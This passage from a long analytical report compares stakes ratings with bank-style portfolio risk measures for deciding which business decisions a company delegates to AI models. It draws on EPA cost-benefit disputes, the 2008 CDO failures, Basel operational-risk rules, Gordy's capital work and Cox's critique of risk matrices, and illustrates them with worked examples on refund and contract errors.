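A dispute over American air pollution rules shows what can happen when a harm has no price. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), on stationary combustion turbines. The agency put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* objects that the analysis counts only the costs to industry. W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Newsday that the change in effect values the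 lives saved at zero. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, replied that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026).

The EPA's worry about false precision resembles Nagaraj and Lee's worry about hidden value judgements. But when only one side of a comparison is in dollars, readers tend to count only the dollars. The EPA will keep counting emissions, but the Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* points out that emissions counts alone are almost no guide to health. If a report to the invented company's board listed $400,000 of expected losses and, further down, "ten records", the board could easily count only the dollars too.

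Nagaraj and Lee would answer that a hard limit is different from a price of zero. Anyone willing to pay enough can cause a harm that has a price, while a ceiling rules out some harms no matter what anyone would pay. This is a good argument for a ceiling of zero. Any higher ceiling allows some harm, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on safety.

Their own results show that separate limits imply an exchange rate between harms. For each limit they calculate a *shadow price*, the amount a company would save on safeguards by loosening the limit slightly. In their example, loosening the data limit by one unit saves 0.48 units of cost, and loosening the compliance limit by one unit saves 0.30. A company that accepts those limits is treating one unit of data exposure as worth 1.6 units of compliance breach.

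The same thing happens with deletions. At $50 an hour, the 184 hours of approvals would cost about $9,200, or $1,200 for each wrong deletion stopped, not counting the cost of refusing legitimate requests. A second, independent reviewer would cost the same and stop about 1.8 more wrong deletions, at about $5,000 each. A company that pays for the first reviewer but not the second implicitly values preventing a wrong deletion at between $1,200 and $5,000.

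The company would benefit from writing down a plausible range of prices for a wrong deletion. At any price below $5,000, refunds are riskier than deletions by every measure in the first table, so the company could rank the two classes without agreeing on an exact figure. It would need to debate the price only if the range extended above $5,000. It could also set a yearly limit on wrong deletions in case the range is mistaken.

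Gooen's *Delegation Risk* puts every harm in dollars from the start, so very different activities can be compared. Nuclear plants aim for about one case of core damage per million reactor-years, so if an accident costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $10,000 a year per reactor. Gooen calls the risk from his AI research assistant "roughly comparable", at about $8,000 a year. His total leaves out $1,000 a month for buggy code, and including it would make the assistant twice as risky as the reactor. Hardly anyone would accept that comparison, because only the reactor can cause a $10 billion loss at once.

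### Who bears the losses

A total also doesn't show how losses are divided among people. Suppose the refund model wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds a year at $100 each, a total of $200,000. If 2,000 customers each lose $100, most will be annoyed and forget about it. But if the model always misreads requests written in a certain dialect, 200 customers might each be refused ten times and lose $1,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, and the company's accounts would show a gain in both. Robodebt's false debts were similarly concentrated on people with uneven earnings, who could be affected year after year.

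The company can test for this by grouping errors by customer instead of by week. Suppose 100,000 customers each make ten refund requests a year. If the model made errors at random on 0.2% of requests, only about 18 customers would suffer two or more. If the errors all fell on the same 200 customers, a random sample of individual refunds would still show an error rate of about 0.2%. If staff instead checked all ten requests from 1,000 random customers, they would have an 86% chance of finding at least one customer whom the model had refused every time.

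A limit on refusals per customer would reduce the harm even before anyone finds the cause. For example, the company could send a customer's case to a person after the second refusal in a year. This would add little work, because few customers are refused twice unless they often return things or the model keeps getting their requests wrong.

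## Did these measures work for banks?

Banks have used default rates, correlations and bad-year losses for decades, so their record is the best evidence of how far a company could trust the same measures for AI decisions. The worst failure came in 2007 and 2008, when rating agencies cut many bonds from the top rating to junk soon after issue. They had rated them with a version of the hidden-score model. Regulators have since moved to stop banks from using their own models to set capital against operational losses, the banking losses most like AI errors.

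### How risky loans became top-rated bonds

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim only 1%, which makes the senior half of the pool much safer than either bond.

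The senior claim is safer than the bonds only if they don't always default together. If they did, it would fail 10% of the time, as often as each bond. A company that has one model check another's refunds is similarly relying on the two models not failing together.

Banks also repeated the process. They could pool the junior claims from two such deals and slice the new pool. Its senior claim would fail only if both junior claims failed, a 3.6% chance if all the bonds are independent. Bankers call a sliced pool of this kind a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and one made from slices of other CDOs a CDO-squared. By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 structured issues with the top rating, AAA. About 60% of structured products worldwide had that rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

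### How a modest error changed the ratings

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to test how fragile such ratings were. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would pay back half its value if it defaulted. Bonds in the same pool had a correlation of 0.20, and the pools were unrelated. The first slice of each pool took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle slice took the next 6%, and the safest slice took the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and cut that pool in the same way.

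The table shows how the ratings change when one assumption is wrong. It leaves out plus and minus signs. BBB is the lowest grade that counts as a safe investment.

| Slice | As assumed | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, first round | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| Safest, first round | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| Middle, second round | AAA | BBB | Off the scale | B | C |
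| Safest, second round | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Most of the fragility came from the second round, which sliced up slices from the first. If the default rate had been 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds themselves would have stayed in the BB range, but the second round's middle slice would have fallen from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that slice would have lost half its expected value. Doubling the default rate also lowered the rating of the first round's safest slice, but cut its expected payoff by only 0.01%.

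The correlations in this example must be converted before they can be compared with the figures for refunds. Coval and colleagues describe 0.20 as the correlation between two bonds' defaults, but their results, such as a 97.5% chance of at least one default among 100 bonds, match the single-factor model only if 0.20 is the weight on the common factor. The latent correlation is the square of that weight, or 0.04, and the table's 0.40 and 0.60 become 0.16 and 0.36. So the error that lowered the middle slice's rating from AAA to B was the difference between latent correlations of 0.04 and 0.16. The Basel Committee's figures for credit cards and mortgages, 0.04 and 0.15, differ by about as much.

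The real ratings did about as badly. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the slices it had rated in CDOs made from mortgage and consumer-loan securities, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA slices that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk. An index of 20 BBB-rated mortgage bonds from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. A downgrade or a low price isn't a loss of principal, but these changes are far too large to explain by bad luck.

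All the inputs were wrong in the same direction. More borrowers defaulted than expected, they defaulted together because the pools held loans from the same regions and years, and lenders recovered less because forced sales pushed prices down. Subprime lending had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history to learn from. The simulation treated its 40 pools as unrelated throughout, but real mortgage pools were related, so it probably understates the damage to the second round.

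### Which modelling mistakes cost the most

Many things went wrong at once in the crisis, so it can't show which mistake mattered most. Tarashev and Zhu used simulation to separate the mistakes. They drew 3,000 random portfolios of 1,000 company loans, calculated the capital each portfolio truly needed at the 99.9% level, and then introduced one simplification at a time.

| Simplification | Effect on calculated capital |
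|---|---|
| One common factor instead of many | 1% too low |
| Treating 1,000 loans as infinitely many | 5% too low |
| Giving every company the same correlation | 12% too high |
| Assuming an average correlation of 0.12 when the true figure is 0.098 | 18% too high |
| Assuming 0.06 instead | 32% too low |
| Using a bell curve when company values have fatter tails | 18% to 46% too low |

The last row is the earlier range of 22% to 86%, now measured against the capital truly needed. The share-price data supported only the upper end but covered less than five years, so the researchers also tested milder cases.

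The formula's simplifications hardly matter for a large portfolio, but the numbers users put into it matter a great deal. Portfolio size matters when the portfolio is small. With 200 loans, the figure in the second row rises from 5% to 19%.

Using the same correlation for every company overestimated risk only because the riskier companies in the data were less correlated with the others. A set of AI decisions might have the opposite pattern. If refunds had both the highest error rate and the most clustered errors, using one average correlation for all classes of decision would underestimate losses in a bad year.

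More data improve the estimates only slowly. Even with 25 years of monthly returns, an estimate could still be 18% off, even if the true correlation never changed. *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* describes investment funds that relied on shares and bonds moving in opposite directions, as they had since the late 1990s. In March 2020 the two fell together, their correlation rose above 0.6, and the funds lost between 13% and 43%.

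### Why regulators turned against banks' models of their own mistakes

Operational losses come from a bank's own failures, whereas mortgage defaults are failures by borrowers. A bank that let an AI model decide refunds would record any mistaken refunds as operational losses.

The Basel Committee at first judged that very few banks, if any, had an adequate model of these losses, as quoted in bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*. By June 2004 the Committee had a better opinion of the models and let banks use them to set capital, usually with the loss distribution approach. The rules published by the BIS required a sound risk-management system, enough skilled staff, and a trial period during which supervisors monitored the model.

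Twelve years later, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to end the arrangement. The Committee said the models were complex, and banks built them so differently that nobody could compare the results. As a result, the capital figures varied too much and people lost confidence in them. The Committee wanted to replace the models with a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses.

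Banks objected that the change would discourage investment in modelling and make the world riskier, according to *Adios AMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. But many kept their models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks were adapting them for the part of the rules in which supervisors review each bank's particular risks. So banks could still use the models to understand their risks, but not to set their own minimum capital.

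The United States has moved more slowly. The OCC (2023), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies proposed to drop internal models for loans and operational losses. They argued that the models depend on subjective choices, that checking those choices can take many years because severe losses are rare, and that banks with similar risks had ended up with different capital requirements. The agencies' new proposal, issued in March 2026, would also drop these models and would base operational-risk capital on a bank's volume of business, according to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, the largest US banks remain under the old framework, which has historically relied on internal models, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*.

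### A forecast nobody can check

The agencies' point about the years needed to check a model is the most serious one for AI. Suppose a bank estimates that it will lose more than a certain amount only once in 1,000 years, and then goes several years without such a loss. The table shows how little evidence those years provide that the estimate is right.

| True frequency of the loss | Chance of 5 years without it | Chance of 20 years without it |
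|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.5% | 98% |
| Once in 100 years | 95% | 82% |
| Once in 20 years | 77% | 36% |

If a bank estimates that a loss will happen once in 1,000 years, and it actually happens 50 times as often, the bank will still probably go five years without one. Showing at 95% confidence that the loss happens less than once a century takes about 300 years without one, and supporting the original estimate takes about 3,000.

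Pooling records across companies is of limited help. Six hundred companies with five years of records each on their AI decisions would have 3,000 company-years between them. But if most of them rented models from the same few suppliers during those years, their bad years would coincide, and the pooled record would provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent years.

Trading is different because a desk can compare its forecast with the result every day, and a year of results is enough to expose a bad model. For this reason, the 2023 proposal let banks keep internal models for some trading. If a desk estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, it should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If the true share is 5%, it should see about a dozen, and the chance of seeing four or fewer is less than 1%.

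AI decisions fall between the two. A company that uses AI to decide a million refunds a year can learn within weeks, by checking a sample, that its estimate of the ordinary error rate is wrong. But to check the correlation, it has to see how refund decisions perform across separate policy changes, model updates and attacks, and only a few of those happen each year.

### The reward for a low correlation

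If nobody can check a number, whoever chooses it has a reason to choose a convenient one. Suppose the invented company makes its refund department hold a reserve equal to the bad-year loss minus the expected loss, at a cost of 10% a year. At a latent correlation of 0.20, the reserve is $4.5 million and costs $450,000 a year. At 0.02, it is about $0.5 million and costs about $50,000. Choosing the lower correlation saves the department about $400,000 a year, twice what it expects to lose on wrong refunds.

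The department would probably get away with using the lower correlation. Under that correlation, a year with more than $0.68 million of losses should happen once in 1,000 years. If the true correlation is 0.20, such a year comes about once in 15 years, so the department has a 71% chance of going five years without one. It could also arrive at a low estimate without lying, because the usual estimators tend to underestimate the correlation when the history is short, and a department can choose among several defensible ones.

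The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to US regulators, makes the same argument about banks. When a bank's own model sets its capital, managers will partly judge the model by how much capital it requires, even if the bank's internal controls are good. Evidence that this happened is harder to find. *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* records that the Swiss bank UBS acknowledged "shortcuts" that left some risks out of its calculations before 2008, though carelessness could explain them. Rating agencies could also gain from generous ratings. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products, more than from rating ordinary company bonds, but that doesn't prove the fees affected the ratings.

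The simplest remedy is to have someone else choose the correlation, as the Basel Committee does for loans. The 2023 proposal also had an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own trading models can lower its total requirement. The invented company could let its finance department set the refund correlation at 0.20 until its records support a different value. It could also reject any bad-year estimate below about $2.4 million, which is half the estimate at that correlation.

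### How far the other remedies help

Regulators have responded to criticisms of value at risk partly by replacing it. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports that the US proposal would switch trading risk to expected shortfall, following the Basel rules. Expected shortfall accounts for the size of losses beyond the threshold, which value at risk ignores, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen correlation. If the refund department set its latent correlation at 0.02 instead of 0.20, its expected shortfall would drop from $6.4 million to about $0.8 million. Expected shortfall is also harder to check, because it depends on the size of losses that almost never appear in the records.

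Stress tests avoid the need to estimate the correlation, but somebody still has to estimate what the assumed event would cost. The Federal Reserve uses models for this in its yearly test of large banks. In September 2026 it adopted changes meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks also had to hold capital twice for some risks, once under the general rules and once because of the test. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff propose raising the general requirement for operational and trading risk and lowering the projected losses in the test, so that the changes roughly cancel out. A company that calculates both a bad-year loss and a stress loss for refunds should likewise plan for the larger of the two, not their sum.

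Limits that don't rely on a risk model protect most directly against a bad model. Banks must meet a leverage ratio, which requires the same minimum capital for every dollar of exposure, however risky. The 2023 proposal justifies it as a guard against banks and regulators underestimating risk. The cap on exposure before detection serves the same purpose for AI decisions. It does depend on one estimate, the number of days before somebody notices a fault, but the company can measure that by planting wrong refunds to its own test accounts and timing how long staff take to find them.

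Simple limits also treat careful and careless operations alike. The Risk Accounting Standards Board gives the example of two payment businesses with the same income, one running on ageing software with unresolved audit findings and the other on well-tested systems. Under a measure based on business volume, both would have to hold similar amounts of capital. The Board wants regulators to collect data on such conditions, but it develops measures of this kind and so has an interest in their adoption. It cites Federal Reserve research which found that past operational losses help to predict future ones, and that the frequency of a bank's losses is a better guide than their size. If the same holds for AI, a rising number of errors would be a useful warning even if each one did little damage.

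Companies can rerun AI decisions, a remedy banks lack because they can't rerun 2008 with different borrowers. The hypothetical company can make up 200 policy changes, run a few hundred old refund requests through the model under each, and count how many it gets wrong. The result would replace the stress test's guess that a misread policy makes one refund decision in ten wrong.

The company would also learn something about frequency, though much less. If none of the 200 invented changes led to a serious misreading, the true share of changes that do is probably below 1.5%. With ten real policy changes a year, that would mean at most about one serious misreading every seven years. To support a claim of one in 1,000 years, the company would need about 30,000 invented changes without a failure. A computer could run that many, but they would have to resemble the changes the company will actually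 make, and its staff would probably keep inventing the same few kinds.

### Which failures carry over to AI

Companies that delegate decisions to AI have almost exactly the same problem of a short and favourable history. Subprime lenders had about a decade of rapid growth behind them when defaults rose, and most companies have been delegating to AI for less time than that. Departments, like banks, have an incentive to choose a low correlation when their budget or permission to delegate depends on the result. Companies also risk stacking safety checks as if they were independent, as the makers of CDO-squareds did with their slices.

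Mortgage defaults in 2007 had shared causes, so *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* seems to overstate the difference when it warns that AI failures, unlike financial ones, are systematic. Financial firms underestimated how strongly those causes linked the defaults, and a company could make the same mistake with refunds delegated to AI.

Two of the forces that made the 2008 crisis so bad have no close equivalent when a company delegates decisions to AI. A bank that discovers it has made bad mortgages is stuck with them for years, while a company can switch off a faulty refund model the same day. And when many banks sold the same assets at once, they drove down prices and increased each other's losses. One retailer's mistaken refunds don't cost it more when other retailers make the same mistake, unless fraudsters have learned to exploit a model the retailers all use. The company's losses therefore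 depend much more than a bank's on how quickly it notices a fault, and it can practise detecting faults.

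## Could these measures replace stakes ratings?

A company that uses stakes ratings sorts decisions by how much harm one mistake could do and delegates the lowest-stakes decisions first. Three US bank supervisors recommend grading models on a wider basis in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. They advise banks to judge each model by its *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose, and to examine more material models more closely. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the business, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

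At the invented company, refunds would rank above contracts by exposure ($100 million against $20 million). The agencies also advise banks to assess the risk of all their models together and to look for shared assumptions, data and methods that could make several go wrong at once. This is close to the loan-book approach. But the advice is voluntary, and it doesn't cover the refund model because the agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

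The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (November 2026) announced a framework for bank examiners that covers AI agents ("super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI). OCC staff suggest classifying an agent by the potential consequences of its failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments might therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. However, the OCC says examiners should not infer any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The guidance that asks banks to look for shared causes excludes agents, so neither document asks banks to assess the combined risk of their agents.

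State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own version. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

Any company can keep a similar register of its AI agents and grade each one by autonomy, reversibility and reach. The refund agent acts alone, the company recovers only a fifth of the agent's wrong payments, and each action affects one customer. An agent that handled exchanges would get nearly the same grades. The register would show two modest risks, even if both agents relied on the same out-of-date policy summary.

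### When a rating is enough

Regulators also use ratings for loans. Under a ratings-based rule, the capital a bank holds against a loan depends only on that loan's own features, whereas in most models of a loan book it also depends on the bank's other loans. In *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, Michael Gordy (2002) showed that the two approaches agree only if a single common factor drives all the correlation between borrowers and no loan is more than a tiny share of the book.

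With the bad-year formula, a bank can work out each loan's term without looking at the rest of the book. In a large book with a single common factor, the one-in-1,000 loss is the expected loss when that factor is at its one-in-1,000 low. That expected loss is a sum with one term per loan, and each term depends only on its own loan.

For delegated decisions, the term is

charge per decision = loss per error × bad-year error rate.

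A refund needs about $4.70 of cover ($100 × 4.7%), and a contract needs about $1,130 ($40,000 × 2.8%). One contract is therefore about 240 times as risky as one refund, which supports the manager's higher rating for contracts. But the company decides 2,000 refunds for every contract, so refunds together need more than eight times as much cover as contracts do.

A fixed rating for each class would work under Gordy's conditions, but it would have to account for the error rate, volume and latent correlation as well as the stakes. If the latent correlation were 0.02 instead of 0.20, the charge for a refund would fall to about $0.70.

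The rating should also use expected shortfall and not value at risk. Gordy points out that value at risk can fall as correlation rises, and the record deletions show how. They have an error rate of 0.05%, and the bad-year formula gives these results for 20,000 deletions:

| Latent correlation | Wrong deletions in a one-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 330 |
| 0.90 | 2,560 |
| 0.99 | 310 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the model gets nearly all the deletions right or nearly all of them wrong. A year in which it gets nearly all of them wrong comes about once in 2,000 years, so a one-in-1,000 threshold misses it and gives the most dangerous case the best rating. Gordy proved that, under the same two conditions, expected shortfall also gives each loan a charge that depends only on its own features.

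Real loan portfolios break both conditions, but breaking the size condition does little harm. Gordy found that the error halves when the number of loans doubles, so a simple add-on can correct it. The add-on matters most when defaults are rare. A portfolio of 200 loans rated A needs about twice the capital the formula gives, while 200 loans with the lowest rating he tested need only 1.5% more.

### Several causes at once

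Gordy found no such simple correction when there are several common factors. In his example, a bank that lends only in the United States merges with another bank. If the other bank's borrowers are also American, the merged bank needs as much capital as the two did separately. If they are European, it needs less, because recessions in Europe and America don't always coincide. The right capital charge for an American loan therefore depends on the bank's other loans.

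AI decisions also have several common factors, including model updates, policy summaries, databases and attackers. If refunds and contracts go wrong for the same reason, each contract needs the $1,130 worked out above. If contracts go wrong for a separate reason, their losses will probably be ordinary in a year when refund losses are terrible, and each contract adds only about $400, roughly its expected loss. No fixed rating can be right in both cases. Gordy allows one exception, for a cause that affects only a very small share of the book, so the company could ignore an odd invoice layout that one minor supplier uses.

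A company could still use fixed ratings if it assumed that all failures share one cause. The total would then be too high. If the ratings used expected shortfall and the figure for each class was right, the total could never be too low. The company would therefore be safe, but it would delegate less than it could.

Ratings from someone else's data could instead be too low. Gordy warned that a formula fitted to a broad international mix of borrowers could leave a regional lender with far too little capital. Similarly, a rating based on companies that spread their work across several models would be too low for a company that relies on one.

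Gordy called the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" but thought regulators could use it for the time being. Most banks with portfolio models were in effect already making the same assumption. He also had a practical reason for wanting stable charges, which was that a loan officer won't accept a system in which a loan is profitable on Monday and unprofitable on Tuesday because another department has made some loans. A head of contracts would likewise object to losing permission to use AI because the refund department had started using it.

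### Why ranked lists fail

Managers usually turn stakes ratings into a ranked list and work down it until they reach their limit. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that choosing which risks to reduce this way generally gives poor results when the options' uncertain benefits are correlated. The same is true when choosing what to delegate.

Suppose the company is considering three more classes: warranty claims, exchanges and account changes. The model relies on the policy summary for exchanges, the customer database for account changes, and both for warranty claims. Each source independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year. Either fault would cost $1.4 million in warranty claims. A faulty summary would also cost $3 million in exchanges, and a faulty database would also cost $3 million in account changes. The company wants to avoid losing more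 than $4 million.

| Delegated | Expected loss | Chance of losing more than $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claims | $140,000 | 0% |
| Exchanges | $150,000 | 0% |
| Account changes | $150,000 | 0% |
| Warranty claims and exchanges | $290,000 | 5% |
| Warranty claims and account changes | $290,000 | 5% |
| Exchanges and account changes | $300,000 | 0.25% |

Warranty claims are the best single class to delegate because they have the lowest expected loss and the smallest maximum loss. But they don't belong in the best pair, because their losses share a cause with those of each other class. No ranked list can produce both choices, since it always keeps the first class when adding a second. A ranked list would work if the company cared only about its average loss.

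Cox recommends choosing the best combination instead. That is easy for a company with few decision classes, because ten classes have only 1,024 combinations and a computer can calculate the bad-year loss of each.

Many organisations build their lists from a *risk matrix*, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When frequent problems tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Delegated decisions probably follow that pattern, because companies make many small decisions and few big ones.

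Suppose a company calls a class of decisions low-frequency if it has fewer than 1,000 errors a year, and low-severity if an error costs less than $1,000. A class with 900 errors of $900 each is low on both, though it loses $810,000 a year. A class with ten errors of $1,100 each loses only $11,000 a year, but it gets a higher priority because it is high-severity.

Registers that grade several features have the same weakness. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) repeats an example from Cox and two colleagues, in which analysts score threats from 1 to 6 on three features and call 3 and 4 medium and 5 and 6 high. A threat that scores 3, 3 and 6 gets two mediums and a high, so it looks more serious than one that scores 4, 4 and 4 and gets three mediums. But if the features multiply, as probability, severity and reach do in Nagaraj and Lee's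 formula, the second threat is larger, with a product of 64 against 54.

### What each class adds to the book

Banks use a loan's *marginal contribution* to measure how much it adds to the risk of the book. For delegated decisions, this is the average loss from one class of decisions in the years that are worst for the whole book. The company could simulate 100,000 years for all its classes together, sort the years by total loss and average the losses from contracts in the years around the 100th worst. For expected shortfall, it would average over the 100 worst years. Either way, the contributions of the classes add up to the total for the book.

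| | Refunds | Contracts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes rating | Low | High | |
| Bad-year loss alone | $4.7 million | $0.72 million | |
| Marginal contribution, separate causes | $4.7 million | $0.2 million | $4.9 million |
| Marginal contribution, shared cause | $4.7 million | $0.56 million | $5.3 million |

The company would delegate refunds first if it went by stakes ratings, but contracts first if it went by bad-year loss. If it has already delegated refunds, adding contracts raises the bad-year loss by $0.2 million, or by $0.56 million if the two classes share a cause. Both figures are lower than the $0.72 million that contracts alone would lose in a bad year. Part of that $0.72 million comes from chance variation across only 500 decisions, and this variation adds less than $10,000 when refunds make up most of the bad-year loss.

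Neither order reflects what the company gains from delegating. Suppose the model saves $2 a refund and $300 a contract compared with staff, after allowing for the errors each would make. Delegating would then save $2 million a year on refunds and $150,000 on contracts.

| | Refunds | Contracts, separate cause | Contracts, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bad-year loss | $4.7 million | $0.21 million | $0.56 million |
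| Yearly benefit | $2 million | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Added loss per $1 of benefit | $2.40 | $1.40 | $3.70 |

Contracts are now the better choice if they have their own cause, and refunds are better if the cause is shared. This holds for any benefit between about $180 and $480 a contract. Refunds always come first below that range, and contracts always come first above it. The benefits are invented, but the example shows that a manager may need to know whether two classes share a policy summary before deciding which to delegate first.

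The company can also delegate part of a class. In a class as large as refunds, the bad-year loss rises in proportion to the share the model handles. Suppose the company will accept a bad-year loss of at most $3 million.

| What the company delegates | Share of refunds that fits | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | 64% | $1.27 million |
| All contracts, then refunds, separate causes | 59% | $1.33 million |
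| All contracts, then refunds, shared cause | 51% | $1.18 million |

Choosing carefully which refunds to leave with clerks helps more than choosing them at random. Clerks could handle refunds on sale items for the first month after a policy change, when the model is most likely to misread the policy. Leaving a random tenth of all refunds with clerks would also help staff find faults. If the model started paying cash for sale items while the clerks gave store credit, staff could see the difference within a day or two.

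### What ratings do better

A stakes rating needs no track record. When a company first considers letting a model approve expense claims, nobody knows the model's error rate, and its latent correlation may stay uncertain for years, but a manager can already tell that a wrong approval costs a few hundred dollars. Rozell rejects the argument for qualitative ranking, which is that it is simpler, more transparent and needs less data, so officials are more likely to use it in a crisis. He objects that scoring systems hide subjective judgements behind a method that looks objective. He prefers a very simple calculation with real numbers, or an expert's judgement that everyone recognises as a judgement. A company could follow his advice on the first day by calculating its exposure as the number of decisions multiplied by the loss per error.

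Ratings are also better at stopping a single ruinous decision, and they need no calculation. Suppose the company might let the model choose a $20 million warehouse, with a 0.05% chance of a mistake that loses the full $20 million. On its own, this decision has a 99.9% value at risk of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 0.1%. Adding it to the refund book raises the bad-year loss by about $1.1 million. Neither figure would worry a manager much, but the mistake would cost all that the company can afford to lose. Expected shortfall reflects the danger better, because it would more than double, from $6.4 million to about $14 million.

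A stakes rating is also easier to explain to the people affected. A customer whose compensation claim went to a person can understand that the company doesn't let AI decide claims above $10,000, but one whose claim went to the model would be less satisfied to hear that claims added little to the company's total risk that quarter. Under a portfolio measure, the company could treat two customers with identical claims differently because it had delegated something unrelated between the two claims. Where explanations matter legally, as they may for loans or benefits, the simpler rule has a large advantage.

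### Two formal approaches

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when someone should delegate to an agent without being sure of its beliefs or values. They consider the agent's accuracy, how well its values match the person's, and its reach (the decisions it can get access to). They prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that a person who learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted would have to agree with all its preferences. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment.

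For one kind of decision, these measures compare the agent's gains from right choices and losses from wrong ones with what the person would achieve alone, averaged over the decisions each would face, which may differ. In one example, Alice and Bob judge gambles equally well, but Alice can choose among three boxes and Bob among five. The extra boxes are good, so Bob averages $1.90 a box and Alice $0.67, and she should delegate to him. Similarly, an AI might be worth using because it could answer customers at night.

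Another example from Herrmann and colleagues doesn't support its conclusion. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. She would lose money on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before choosing whether to open it, but he is more cautious than Alice and charges $50. They conclude that Alice should hire him. But the box is worth opening only if Bob rules out the $400 loss. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average gain is then $117. So even someone who used Bob's information perfectly would make an average of only $29 a box, which is less than his fee. The example would work with a $5 fee, so a somewhat misaligned agent can still be worth using.

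Like Gooen's sum, this method compares averages and doesn't account for whether mistakes tend to occur together. It can help a company decide whether a class of decisions is worth delegating, but not how much of it to delegate.

Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, do look at bad outcomes. Their algorithm chooses which AI agents should carry out the successive steps of a task, so as to minimise value at risk. Suppose one agent reads a customer's receipt and another applies the refund policy, and the company accepts a 5% chance of exceeding some level of harm. The algorithm might allot 2% to the first agent and 3% to the second, then estimate from samples the harm that each exceeds that often. The pair exceeds the larger of these two figures at most 5% of the time. The algorithm tries different splits and builds up the best sequence step by step, so it doesn't have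 to test every combination, of which there would be 59,049 with ten steps and three candidates for each.

Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is close to the best possible if the agents' losses are independent. In tests on simulated control tasks that resemble video games, it also held up under a reasonable amount of correlation. But they define the loss of a sequence as the worst violation by any one agent, so correlated failures lower the risk. If two agents each fail 5% of the time, at least one fails 9.75% of the time when their failures are independent, but only 5% when they always fail together. Correlation has the opposite effect when a company adds up losses over a million refunds, because shared causes make a bad year worse. The algorithm could help design the process for one refund, but it would need a different measure of loss to manage the combined risk of all the refunds.

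### Using both

The strengths of the two methods suggest that the company could use ratings to bar some decisions outright and portfolio measures to limit and rank the rest. Banks did something similar more than twenty years ago. Gordy noted that many large banks used fixed ratings to allocate capital to individual loans, even when they had models of their whole portfolio.

The bar would cover any decision that could do unacceptable harm alone. The invented company might have its staff decide on contracts worth more than $250,000 and on any immediate, permanent deletion of customer records. Nagaraj and Lee would insist on preventing irreversible harm, so the company should remove the model's ability to take such actions rather than only instruct it not to take them. A bar avoids some of Cox's objections to matrices because it needs only one boundary, and nobody has to rank the decisions on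 either side.

The company would then apply its $5 million cap on the amount one model can put at risk before anyone notices a fault. If staff catch refund faults within a week, refunds take up $1.9 million of the cap. Bad contract terms may not show until renewal, so each contract counts for its full $40,000, and only 77 of the 500 fit within the remaining $3.1 million. If the company used another supplier's model for contracts, 125 would fit under that model's own $5 million cap.

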